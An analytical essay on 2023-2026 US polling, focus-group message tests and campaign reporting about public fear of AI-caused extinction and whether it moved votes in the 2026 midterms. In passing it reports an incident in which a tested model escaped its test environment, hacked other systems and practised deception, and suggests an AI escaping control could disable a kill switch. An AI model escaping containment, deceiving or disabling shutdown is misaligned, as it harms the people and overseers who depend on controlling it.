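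The poll found a smaller partisan divide than YouGov did that month. Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's, and the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain of extinction. They disagreed more about what to do. Overall, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the possible benefits. Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%.

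In the same poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune. Writers in Undark and Jacobin had voiced the same suspicion about marketing.

The highest figure came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, which reported that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." "Concerned" is vague, and "could", "potentially" and "threaten" each lower the bar, so somebody who thinks extinction very unlikely could still say they are concerned.

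YouGov's September figures for liberals and conservatives imply that about 49% to 56% of adults were concerned that AI *will* end the human race. The looser wording may therefore explain much of the roughly 20-point difference, although the two pollsters also recruit their samples differently.

Many of the 73% may have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. That fits a fear of terrorists with an AI-designed pathogen better than a fear of superintelligence. But "harm" also covers fraud and faked videos, so the answers don't show how people think extinction would happen.

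Pollsters can also raise a figure by adding a condition. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards." Someone who fully trusts the companies to install safeguards could agree. Significant harm is also much broader than extinction, so the result is weak evidence of how many people expect AI to kill everyone.

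The figures of 46% in April 2023, 53% in October 2025, and 63% and 73% in September 2026 each come from a different question, so they don't reliably show how much concern has risen. On YouGov's repeated question, concern was 3 points lower in June 2025 than in April 2023, so the rise from 46% to 53% probably doesn't reflect growing concern. Concern does seem to have risen in 2026, but by much less than the 63% and 73% figures suggest.

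### Does asking "how concerned are you" create concern?

One criticism of these polls is that the question itself suggests there is something to worry about. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction may infer from being asked how concerned they are that sensible people are concerned. YouGov's wording includes "if at all", which softens the suggestion but probably doesn't remove it.

YouGov's own 2023 poll provides good evidence for this. Before naming any causes, it asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 46% were concerned that AI would cause it and 66% that nuclear weapons would. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity is concerned that something will. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging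 a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. At least 23% of people were concerned about nuclear extinction but had not been concerned about extinction a few minutes earlier.

The 41% who were concerned about "a technology" in 2026 fit the same pattern. Nuclear weapons and AI are both technologies, so the figure should have been at least as high as the figure for either, but it was slightly lower than the 43% who were concerned about AI alone in June 2025. People seem to report more fear when a pollster gives them a particular danger to picture.

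People may say they are concerned about a cause of extinction even if they think it is unlikely. In 2023, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would end humanity, but in 2025 only 2% put an alien invasion among the three most likely causes. Some of the 46% figure for AI probably reflects a general willingness to be concerned about whatever is on the list, since one in 10 people were concerned about all nine causes. But not everyone who worries about aliens is answering carelessly, so it would be wrong to subtract 25 points from the AI figure.

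On the other hand, people did distinguish between the dangers. Concern ranged from 25% to 66% across the nine causes, and 17% of people were not concerned about any of them. The figure for AI also held steady when YouGov dropped its alarming lead-in. It should have fallen if the lead-in had mostly created the concern.

The cleanest way to measure a wording effect is to give different versions of a question to random parts of one sample. YouGov did this in 2023 with a related question about pausing some AI development for six months. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders' letter and the fears expressed in it, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. With only about 330 people per version, differences this small could be due to chance.

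In YouGov's first April poll, however, the version that mentioned only the letter and the fears it expressed drew 69% support, 8 points more than in the second. The preceding questions, or the week of news between the polls, may have affected support more than the arguments in the question did. Rethink Priorities found 51% support that month when it presented both sides and offered a neutral option, which 20% chose. The neutral option probably lowered support more than the critics' case did.

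Elsey and Moss also warned that on a subject so new to most people, polls may record "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot. This problem was worse in April 2023, when many Americans had only just heard of ChatGPT, than in September 2026, after weeks of headlines about extinction.

The usual defense of the "how concerned" question is that it can still measure change. If the wording adds the same number of points every time, the difference between two polls is unaffected. If it adds 15 points, for example, YouGov's fall from 46% to 36% between April 2023 and late 2024 was really a fall from 31% to 21%, still 10 points. Our World in Data relies on recurring YouGov questions because, it notes, most surveys about AI give only a snapshot, which makes meaningful change hard to track. The defense also applies to comparisons between groups that answered the same question, such as the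 rise among liberals but not conservatives.

The defense works only if the effect of the wording stays constant, and it may not. A suggestion should influence people less once they have firm opinions, so part of the fall in 2024 could come from people who had answered on impulse in 2023 and had since made up their minds. By September 2026 the question had also become partisan. After Trump called the warnings a hoax, a liberal might say "very concerned" partly to disagree with him, so the same question may no longer measure quite what it did in 2023.

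Even if the wording added the same number of points in every poll, the true level of concern would be unknown. In April 2023, 31% of Americans were really concerned about extinction from AI if the wording added 15 points, but only 16% were if it added 30. In either case, concern would have fallen 10 points by late 2024.

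## Issue rankings and message tests: whether the fear affects votes

Fear of extinction from AI probably decided few votes in 2026, because most people who thought extinction likely ranked other issues higher. The best evidence is a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an online magazine, ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Jain reported that 27% of respondents said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI in their top two.

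### Expecting extinction but voting on something else

If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI, only about 2% of the sample, or some 60 people, both thought extinction likely and ranked AI. The Argument published rounded figures, so the true share could be from 1% to 3%.

About 7% of the voters who expected extinction therefore ranked AI among their top two issues (2 ÷ 27), compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). This gap is so small that rounding alone could erase or reverse it. About two-thirds of the people who ranked AI that highly had not called extinction likely, and were presumably thinking of jobs, children or data centers.

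The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" is too strong. With only two places available, a person who put AI third, after grocery prices and health care, would count among the 25%. Others may expect extinction only in the distant future, or see no candidate who could prevent it. Some of the 27% may have agreed with the statement without much conviction, as people often do in polls about AI. If so, the low ranking is partly evidence that the belief is weakly held.

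Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compared the issue to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, polls showed that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to make AI a voting issue.

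The comparison works better for job losses than for extinction. The end of Roe changed the law for millions of people, who could then vote about it. Extinction would leave no voters, so only a smaller disaster or a sufficiently alarming warning could make that fear more salient. The September 2026 warnings were an obvious candidate, and the campaign polls that followed give some idea of how much difference they made.

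### Issue rankings before and after the September warnings

No pollster seems to have published results from a ranking question asked in the same words in both August and October. Those results would be the ideal evidence, but without them the comparison has to rely on polls with different questions.

AI had been gaining importance well before September. In a survey that Gizmodo covered in the spring of 2026, it ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other over the previous year, passing guns, climate change, gas prices and abortion. Respondents' concerns were economic. Nearly four in five worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI.

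Washington had not noticed much of this. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Just 6% picked AI or data centers, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living. (It is a coincidence that this matches the 6% in The Argument's poll, since the staffers were predicting what other people would care about.)

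By October, pollsters were including AI among the issues they asked voters about. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues for their vote. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters called the construction of data centers extremely important to their vote for Congress.

| Date (2026) | Who answered | What the figures count | AI | Another issue |
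|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Senior congressional staffers | Issues they expected to be in voters' top three | 6% | Cost of living, 93% |
| May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Their own top two issues | 6% | – |
| October 1–19 | Registered voters | "Extremely important" to their vote | 30% (data centers) | Iran, 47% |
| October 8–12 | 1,119 adults | Among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |

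The table's 6% and 35% can't be read as a rise, because The Argument let people name only two issues, while people in the AP-NORC poll named at least three on average. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI, which adds up to 337%. Many people who would have put AI fourth in June could therefore have named it in October without changing their minds.

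In the October polls, AI still ranked well behind the leading issues. It trailed the Iran war by 29 points in the AP-NORC poll. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, health care and the war as the top priorities in Gallup's survey. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote. Supporters of both parties wanted the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran (Associated Press, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026).

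PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that on election day about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including health care, immigration and the war, so AI's share must have been small. AI may well have become more important to voters after September, but not by enough to compete with the cost of living.

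Data centers did become a more contentious AI issue over these months. In March, 65% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they opposed building an AI data center in their community, and by late September 72% did. The 7-point rise exceeds the margin of error for the difference, about 5 points. But the March opponents mostly cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), and 41% cited noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so some opponents may also have been afraid of AI itself. Still, electricity costs and water use are enough to explain most of the opposition.

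### Support for slowing and regulating AI

Far more people support restrictions on AI than rank AI as a top issue. Many of the polls that show this come from groups that want restrictions, so it matters who paid for them and what answer choices they offered.

Neither the news agency nor the research institute behind the AP-NORC poll campaigns on AI, so they have no obvious stake in the results. The poll interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. It found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, as Labow reported. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats put more on the environment.

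YouGov (2026) found almost the same total before the warnings, in a poll of May 29 to June 1, with 65% saying AI was advancing too quickly. The parties were much closer then, at 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. The gap was 5 points in that poll and 22 points after Trump had called the warnings a hoax. The two pollsters used different wording and different kinds of panel, which could explain part of the 17-point difference, but probably not all of it. Pew's own trend is a better guide to how the total changed, and it showed growing worry about speed.

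In late September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it described as AI that would outdo people in almost every field, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that 58% opposed letting companies build it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm has worked with campaigners on this subject before. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presented a 2,000-person survey published by the Future of Life Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence.

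The 2026 poll's definition of superintelligence is neutral enough and doesn't mention extinction, but most respondents had probably not thought about the subject until the question described it. Mousicos's headline also goes further than the poll supports, since people can oppose a technology without choosing a candidate because of it.

Support was higher still for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal in September, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. Yet in the Politico poll that month, only 48% wanted developers to pause. Politico's question presented the risks alongside the possible benefits of continuing, and that alone could easily lower support for a pause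 by 10 or 20 points.

People also change their answers when a pollster adds a milder option. The AI Policy Institute, which favors mandatory safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it reports that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. When voters had to choose between mandatory standards and an outright ban, they chose standards by 66% to 21%. Three months later, likely voters backed a ban by a similarly wide margin when Data for Progress offered it alone. The two bans were not identical, but the contrast suggests that many supporters of a ban just want some kind of action.

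The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern for data centers. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred a ban, but support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. The institute has an interest in this result because it makes the institute's preferred policy look moderate, but the 19-point drop is hard to dismiss.

Another dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law would block states from regulating AI. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, has warned against preemption and polled voters on it three times in 2025, with samples of 1,000 in June, 2,000 in September and 1,000 in November. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes the results as overwhelming opposition in both parties. The margin was about 3 to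 1 in June and November. It was 9 to 1 in September, when the institute asked whether Congress should put child safety ahead of laws to help the AI industry, such as preemption. Almost anyone would choose children over an industry, so the 3 to 1 result is a fairer measure of opinion on preemption.

Toscano and Stone's next survey, of almost 6,200 people, tried to use neutral wording, and some respondents even complained that it was biased in favor of AI. Most respondents came from five Republican-leaning states and Michigan, and the rest formed a separate national sample. In the national sample, 62% said states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes, and about 80% wanted AI companies to be legally liable for harms to children.

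In the same survey, 69% of voters said companies should face major fines if an AI system goes rogue and shuts down a power plant. The figure was 70% both for a system that gives instructions to a terrorist and for one that persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide. This suggests that voters were about as willing to punish a large disaster as a nearer harm to one person, at least when the question described both as having already happened.

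### The Engagious message test

Message tests add to polls by showing which arguments change people's opinions. The most informative one on this subject came from Engagious, a firm that tests political and commercial messages. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which sentences they like. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, the first on July 28 and 29 and the second on August 13 and 20. Each round had four groups: conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

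Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or name a client. Even with 30 people in each group, which would be a lot for a focus group, each round would have had only 120 participants. The firm calls its main script "pro-safety" and the rival script the "opposition", and it was clearly looking for the most persuasive way to argue for regulation.

The pro-safety script ended with six policies:

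- the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks;
- AI companies must report worrying incidents;
- companies must have a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis;
- the US tightens export controls on AI chips;
- states may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- citizens get more say over data centers.

In the first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Engagious treats this as an important finding but doesn't explain it. Most likely, it is because each policy also addresses a more ordinary concern. A person who thinks superintelligence is nonsense may still want a say over a nearby data center, or want to keep advanced chips from China, which was a greater concern for the conservatives than the liberals. Incident reports would be useful after any serious hack. A kill switch sounds like an easy precaution, but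 it is the only one of the six that may not work in the case people fear, because an AI system capable of escaping human control might also be able to disable the switch.

Specific policies also appealed more than regulation in general. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and were unenthusiastic about "more regulation", but grudgingly accepted specific measures. Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the US did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

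The first script failed to persuade people that a catastrophe was plausible. It argued that they should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of one. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

One explanation may be that the warnings were only predictions. Engagious wrote that participants in the first round saw the future dangers as conjecture, and people who doubt that experts can foresee such dangers give little weight to their predictions. Distrust of the messengers is another possible explanation, since many people suspect that such warnings are marketing. It may be a weaker one, because conservatives are not obviously more suspicious of these men than liberals are. Musk spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, and in Gallup's 2026 survey Republicans were the group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

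For the second round, Engagious cut the three executives from the script and told the story of the attack on Hugging Face instead. The script now covered present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then the escaped models, then future catastrophes, and finally the six policies. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering. Participants started to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, possibly because Engagious now admitted in the script that the danger sounded like science fiction.

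That admission is one reason to be careful about crediting the whole effect to Hugging Face. Engagious also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants who used AI didn't accept about themselves. Its replacement, the claim that AI is dehumanizing, scored much better. Because several things changed at once and no group heard the old script in August, nobody can say how much each change contributed. News of the attack is an unlikely explanation, since so few participants had heard of it.

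The story may also have persuaded people more than it should have. Engagious summarizes it as a model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and practiced deception. The summary omits that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test and that the damage was small, and an opponent would certainly bring up both. Participants didn't believe the opposition script they heard, which promised spectacular gains in health, food and the economy. But Engagious wrote both scripts, and a company defending itself might have found better arguments.

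Toscano and Stone ran a simpler test, showing voters real quotations without naming the sources. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, the most for any of the five statements. The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation drew 32% agreement and 31% disagreement. Altman's more modest promise that AI would speed up scientific progress did better, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. So optimism about AI can appeal to some voters, at least when it is modest. The pope's statement did best partly because it was vague, and few people oppose moral discernment.

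None of these tests measured votes, and Engagious held its focus groups in August, before the September warnings. Amodei's essay then combined the two arguments Engagious had tested, since it was an executive's warning and cited the Hugging Face attack. But conservatives soon heard the president call such warnings a hoax, and the focus groups hadn't tested how people would respond to the story of the attack after hearing that.

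### Why support for a policy may not change votes

People can tell a pollster that AI companies should have a kill switch without giving up anything else they want. In an election, they have one vote to cast based on taxes, abortion, the war, the candidates' characters and AI. A policy can therefore have the support of 86% of voters and still not change any of their votes, if they all care more about something else.

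AI also affects votes only if voters see a difference between the candidates, and in 2026 many did not. In the October poll by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), 26% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. That was the highest share trusting neither party on any of the 13 issues, ahead of corruption at 41% and well above the economy at 29%. Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders reported for the Associated Press that AP-NORC found 39% trusted neither party on AI, including roughly 3 in 10 people in each party.

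People distinguish more between the parties on AI when a poll pushes them to choose. In a New York Times/Siena poll from mid-September, voters preferred Republicans on AI by 42% to 40%, a statistical tie. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, noted that AI was the only issue on which Republicans led and suggested that it could give them a small opening. But 82% of respondents picked a party in that poll, compared with only 45% in the October poll, so many of those preferences were probably very weak.

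A rough calculation shows how these obstacles combine. If 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues, as in The Argument's poll, that is 60 in every 1,000. If 45% of those 60 trust one party more than the other on AI, 27 are left. Most of them will trust the party they were going to vote for anyway. If one in 10 does not, which is a guess, AI gives about 3 voters in 1,000 a reason to switch. Using the 35% from AP-NORC's looser question instead of the 6% raises this to about 16 in 1,000. If all 16 switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by about 3 points, enough to decide a close race. The estimate depends heavily on which measure of salience is right, and neither was designed for this purpose.

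Toscano and Stone tested the effect on votes more directly. They told each respondent that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. They then asked whether the position would make the respondent more or less likely to vote for that candidate. They assigned the combinations of party and position at random, so differences between the positions should reflect the positions rather than who read about them.

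Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 most pro-Trump states, even among Republican-leaning voters, but not in the rest of the country. Nationally, Republican-leaning voters were fairly neutral about candidates who favored preemption, even though the institute's earlier polls had found strong opposition to it in both parties. Many Republicans apparently disliked the policy but didn't hold it against candidates who supported it.

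Toscano and Stone conclude that a politician's position on AI matters to voters, though they warn readers to take what people say about switching their vote "with a grain of salt." A loyal Republican who likes child safety laws will say that such a law makes her more likely to vote Republican, even though she would have done so anyway. The experiment also showed people a single fact about a candidate, which made AI about as salient as possible. A harder test would also list each candidate's positions on prices, immigration and the war, and see whether AI still made a difference. None of the three positions tested was about extinction.

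Support for AI policy should affect votes more in some elections than in others. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party and often agree on most issues, so voters have fewer other differences to weigh against a disagreement over AI. In a local ballot measure on a data center, people vote on that issue alone.

Broad support can also influence politicians without changing any votes. Lawmakers take little risk in backing incident reporting, since so few voters object to it. But they may also lose little by promising such a law and later dropping it, if its supporters vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

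## Reporting from the campaign trail: what worried voters say

In the fall of 2026, most of the people who told reporters that AI might kill everyone were parents and activists. Politicians and campaign consultants said the voters they met that year talked more about electricity bills, jobs and feeling pushed around by technology companies.

### Parents who fear for their children

Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three, had just dropped her children off at elementary school in Washington, DC, when she saw posts in which AI insiders warned of human extinction. She stopped a block from where she had hugged her 4-year-old goodbye. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said in a CNN report by Shammas (2026), *Parents confront a new fear*.

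Kinder is not a typical parent, since she left her research job at Brookings to start an organization focused on AI's effects on jobs. She probably learned little from the posts, but this time she thought of her own children.

*Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026) summarized the CNN report for Turkish readers and described two more mothers. Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia, thought about climate change for a long time before she decided to have a child. When her son was born three and a half years ago, she had not considered superintelligence. Now she fears it constantly, and she feels that a group of people is holding everyone hostage. Her complaint is partly about who gets to decide, and someone who thinks extinction quite unlikely could share it. Jacob Coxon had similarly argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

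The other mother, from North Carolina, went to Washington to tell her representatives she wanted AI development to stop. Kinder had a broader idea, a group called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk. The name recalls Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which a woman founded after a drunk driver killed her daughter. Recruiting mothers for a campaign against extinction would probably be harder, because nothing would have happened to their children yet.

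A woman in Northbrook, Illinois, told her neighbor, the newspaper columnist Steinberg, that she was worried about AI. Another neighbor was storing freeze-dried food. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg joked about whether they thought AI was going to eat all the food. The joke is a little unfair, since stored food would be useful if a cyberattack shut down the power and the shops. It would be no use against extinction, so the neighbor may have had a smaller disaster in mind. Steinberg mainly wanted somebody to explain how AI would kill people. The conservatives and liberals in Engagious's first focus groups also had trouble seeing how it would, and regarded the future dangers as conjecture.

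Other parents had different worries about AI, or thought the worrying had gone too far. In *AI is changing motherhood for the worse*, McCloskey (2026) described asking ChatGPT whether her sons should share a bedroom, which she would once have asked her sisters and friends. She feared that instant advice would erode the help mothers give one another. *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, an opinion piece in Time by Karnal and Kreiter (2026), argued that people preoccupied with what might go wrong could stop noticing early improvements.

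### Voters with jobs and prices on their minds

In Michigan, young union members told Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic candidates, that they were afraid for the careers they were just beginning. Some worried that they would spend years and go into debt learning a trade, only for AI to take the work. Mamo recalled this at an event a week after the election, according to Mills's Newsweek article *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, had heard much the same from students there, including skilled programmers.

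These fears have little to do with extinction, and some aren't about any one thing. Mamo, who also advised campaigns in Texas, said voters were angry because the world seemed to be "spinning faster and less and less in their control." Someone who feels this way might well tell a pollster that AI could end humanity without having thought much about how it would.

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at the same event that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Both results fit the earlier polls, in which most people supported restrictions on AI but few ranked it as a top issue.

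Unworried people are harder to find in news stories, because a reporter writing about fear of AI has little reason to quote someone who would rather talk about groceries or the Iran war. Polls are a better guide to how many such voters there were. In October, the economy and the war both ranked well above AI. One reason for their calm, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is that most people use AI as a somewhat better search engine and find it only modestly useful. Axios contrasted them with people who build AI or use it obsessively, many of whom fear catastrophe. YouGov's 2023 poll had found a similar pattern among ordinary users.

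### The rally in New York's 17th district

On September 16, eight days after Coxon resigned, the Democratic candidate Cait Conley held a rally in the 17th congressional district, a closely fought seat in the Hudson Valley. Colvin reported that the audience cheered when Conley vowed to ban the data centers that power AI and cloud computing. Nobody directly mentioned AI more broadly or its risks.

The crowd could only cheer what Conley said, so the silence about extinction is better evidence about her campaign than about her supporters. The cheering about data centers is also weak evidence of what they care about. People who go to a rally already like the candidate and will applaud most of her promises, and applause doesn't show which promise would have changed a vote.

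Conley had a good reason to talk about data centers, because her opponent, the Republican congressman Mike Lawler, was running an ad that attacked her for consulting for AI companies and for saying "we need data centers" at a candidate forum. Conley replied that several data centers had come to the district since Lawler won the seat in 2022, and that she favored responsible regulation to keep them from raising nearby residents' utility bills (Vielkind, 2026, *How attacking data centers became smart politics for the left and right*). That position is much milder than the ban she promised, so either she went further in front of a friendly crowd or the ban was narrower than it sounded.

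Conley is a former counterterrorism official, so she could have spoken with some authority about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. Her campaign may have judged that voters didn't want to hear about it, or it may have feared the AI industry's money. Colvin wrote that AI had been a less potent issue in many local races, where some people feared the kind of spending that helped defeat Alex Bores in his primary.

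The subject did come up at a town hall in Michigan on September 11, where the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed said that AI was keeping him up at night and called it an existential risk. Here too, the report describes the candidate's fear but not the audience's. In New York, data centers remained the safer topic. *Hochul gets a vitamin AOC shot* (Lisa, 2026) reports that two Democratic members of Congress were praising Governor Kathy Hochul's fight against them a month before the election.

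### Does anger at data centers express fear of AI?

Bores thinks it partly does. He told Colvin that people objected to the local effects of data centers, but also that the fight over them was "the first time that AI is meeting democracy." In his view, people were "channeling all of their concerns" about AI into it. This is plausible, since a resident of Buffalo has no vote on what OpenAI trains next but can go to a public hearing about a data center planned nearby and may be able to stop it.

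People may oppose data centers simply because they don't want higher bills, less water and more noise. In August, the New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez spent nine days visiting places with existing or proposed data centers, from Buffalo to the Finger Lakes. Some Trump voters talked to her in their living rooms. She told Vielkind that electricity bills were people's top concern, but that people everywhere also talked about big technology companies bullying local communities. Vielkind added that residents and activists worried about jobs.

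*The NY Fights AI Data Centers Tour*, the notice for her trip from Senator Kristen Gonzalez's office, says more than 30 large projects were pending in the state. Together they would need over 11,900 megawatts, nearly double the demand of all New York households. The notice lists higher bills, undrinkable water, noise and few permanent jobs, but no danger from AI itself. Action Network's *Governor Hochul & PSC*, a notice for a rally on October 28, makes similar complaints and adds air pollution and loss of land. The rally's organizers wanted a slower, broader review of the projects and public hearings around the state.

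These lists probably understate other motives. Gonzalez was promoting a bill to protect customers from rising electricity and water costs, and she organized the trip with Food & Water Watch, an environmental group. The October rally took place outside a meeting about the electric grid, where a speech on superintelligence would have been off topic. People who organize against a building also tend to choose objections that officials can act on.

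The objections in Buchanan's focus groups were less practical. According to Mills, participants called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works," and some wondered whether they would be used for more surveillance. Participants were unmoved to hear that data centers run GPS navigation and Netflix, because both already seemed to work fine. These objections support Bores because they don't concern water or noise. But participants were talking about jobs, privacy and distrust of technology companies, and Mills reports nothing about human extinction from the groups.

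The best evidence for Bores's view may be the AI Policy Institute's June poll, in which support for banning a local data center fell by a third when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. If those safeguards dealt with AI itself, they should not have swayed people who objected only to their power bills, so the drop would have come from people whose objection was at least partly about AI.

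The timing suggests that fear of extinction is not a main cause of opposition to data centers. Most adults already opposed a data center in their community in March, six months before the September warnings. The warnings could explain at most the small rise in opposition that followed, and higher bills or new projects could explain that rise just as well.

The pattern by party also suggests that fear of extinction is not the main reason people oppose data centers. By September, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious, so if that fear were the main reason, Republicans should have been noticeably less hostile to data centers. Yet Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in their votes to restrict them. In New York, a plurality of Republicans supported Hochul's one-year pause on large projects, as did majorities of Democrats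 and independents.

So Bores seems right that some opponents bring wider grievances to these fights, but "all of their concerns" is an overstatement. His advocacy group would also benefit if politicians took anger at data centers as a demand for AI laws. A pollster could test his explanation by asking people whether they would accept a silent data center that paid for its own power and recycled its water, and whether they would accept an ordinary factory that was just as quiet and clean. People who accepted only the factory would be objecting to something other than bills, water and noise.

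### Street protests and petitions

Street protests were small, even at the height of the warnings. On September 17, about two dozen people gathered in San Francisco for a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Far more people had read Coxon's resignation post online.

A bigger march took place in the same city in July, before the September warnings and the news of the attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of people met at OpenAI's headquarters and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). Fear of AI was almost certainly no greater in July than in mid-September, so turnout must have depended on other things. The September rally was on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work, and organizers need weeks to plan a march.

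Another September protest, with custom T-shirts and marching robots, called for emergency action on AI. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn, 2026), a hostile post on the conservative site HotAir, stressed how small the protest was. The T-shirts suggest that somebody organized it, as is true of most protests, but they are no reason to think the people wearing them were insincere.

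In October, activists held a nationwide protest called "Freeze AI Now." They wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation by Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). A freeze goes further than Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down.

Online petitions better show how people without an organization behind them express their fears. On September 10, a woman named Mariah started a petition, *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, on Resistbot, a service that sends messages to American officials. She asked Congress to regulate AI and not to rely on voluntary promises from the industry. She argued that if the people developing the technology were asking for rules, everyone else should be very concerned. She also cited an estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction, which she credited to Coxon but was actually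 Evan Hubinger's. The petition collected 233 signatures.

Another petition, Resistbot's *POTUS must care for humanity and halt AI superhuman intelligence development*, gathered 133 signatures. The writer admitted they were not an AI expert, placed Sam Altman at Anthropic instead of OpenAI, and asked governors and state legislatures to demand an international halt. The petition sought support from both Democrats and Republicans but also insulted President Trump at some length.

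### Whom reporters quote

The CNN report shows that some parents fear extinction from AI and describes how they think, but it gives almost no evidence of how common they are. The US has tens of millions of parents, so even if only one in a thousand had this fear, there would still be tens of thousands to interview. The parents in the report are also unusually involved or articulate. Kinder works on AI professionally, Black is a writer, and the mother from North Carolina traveled to Washington to lobby.

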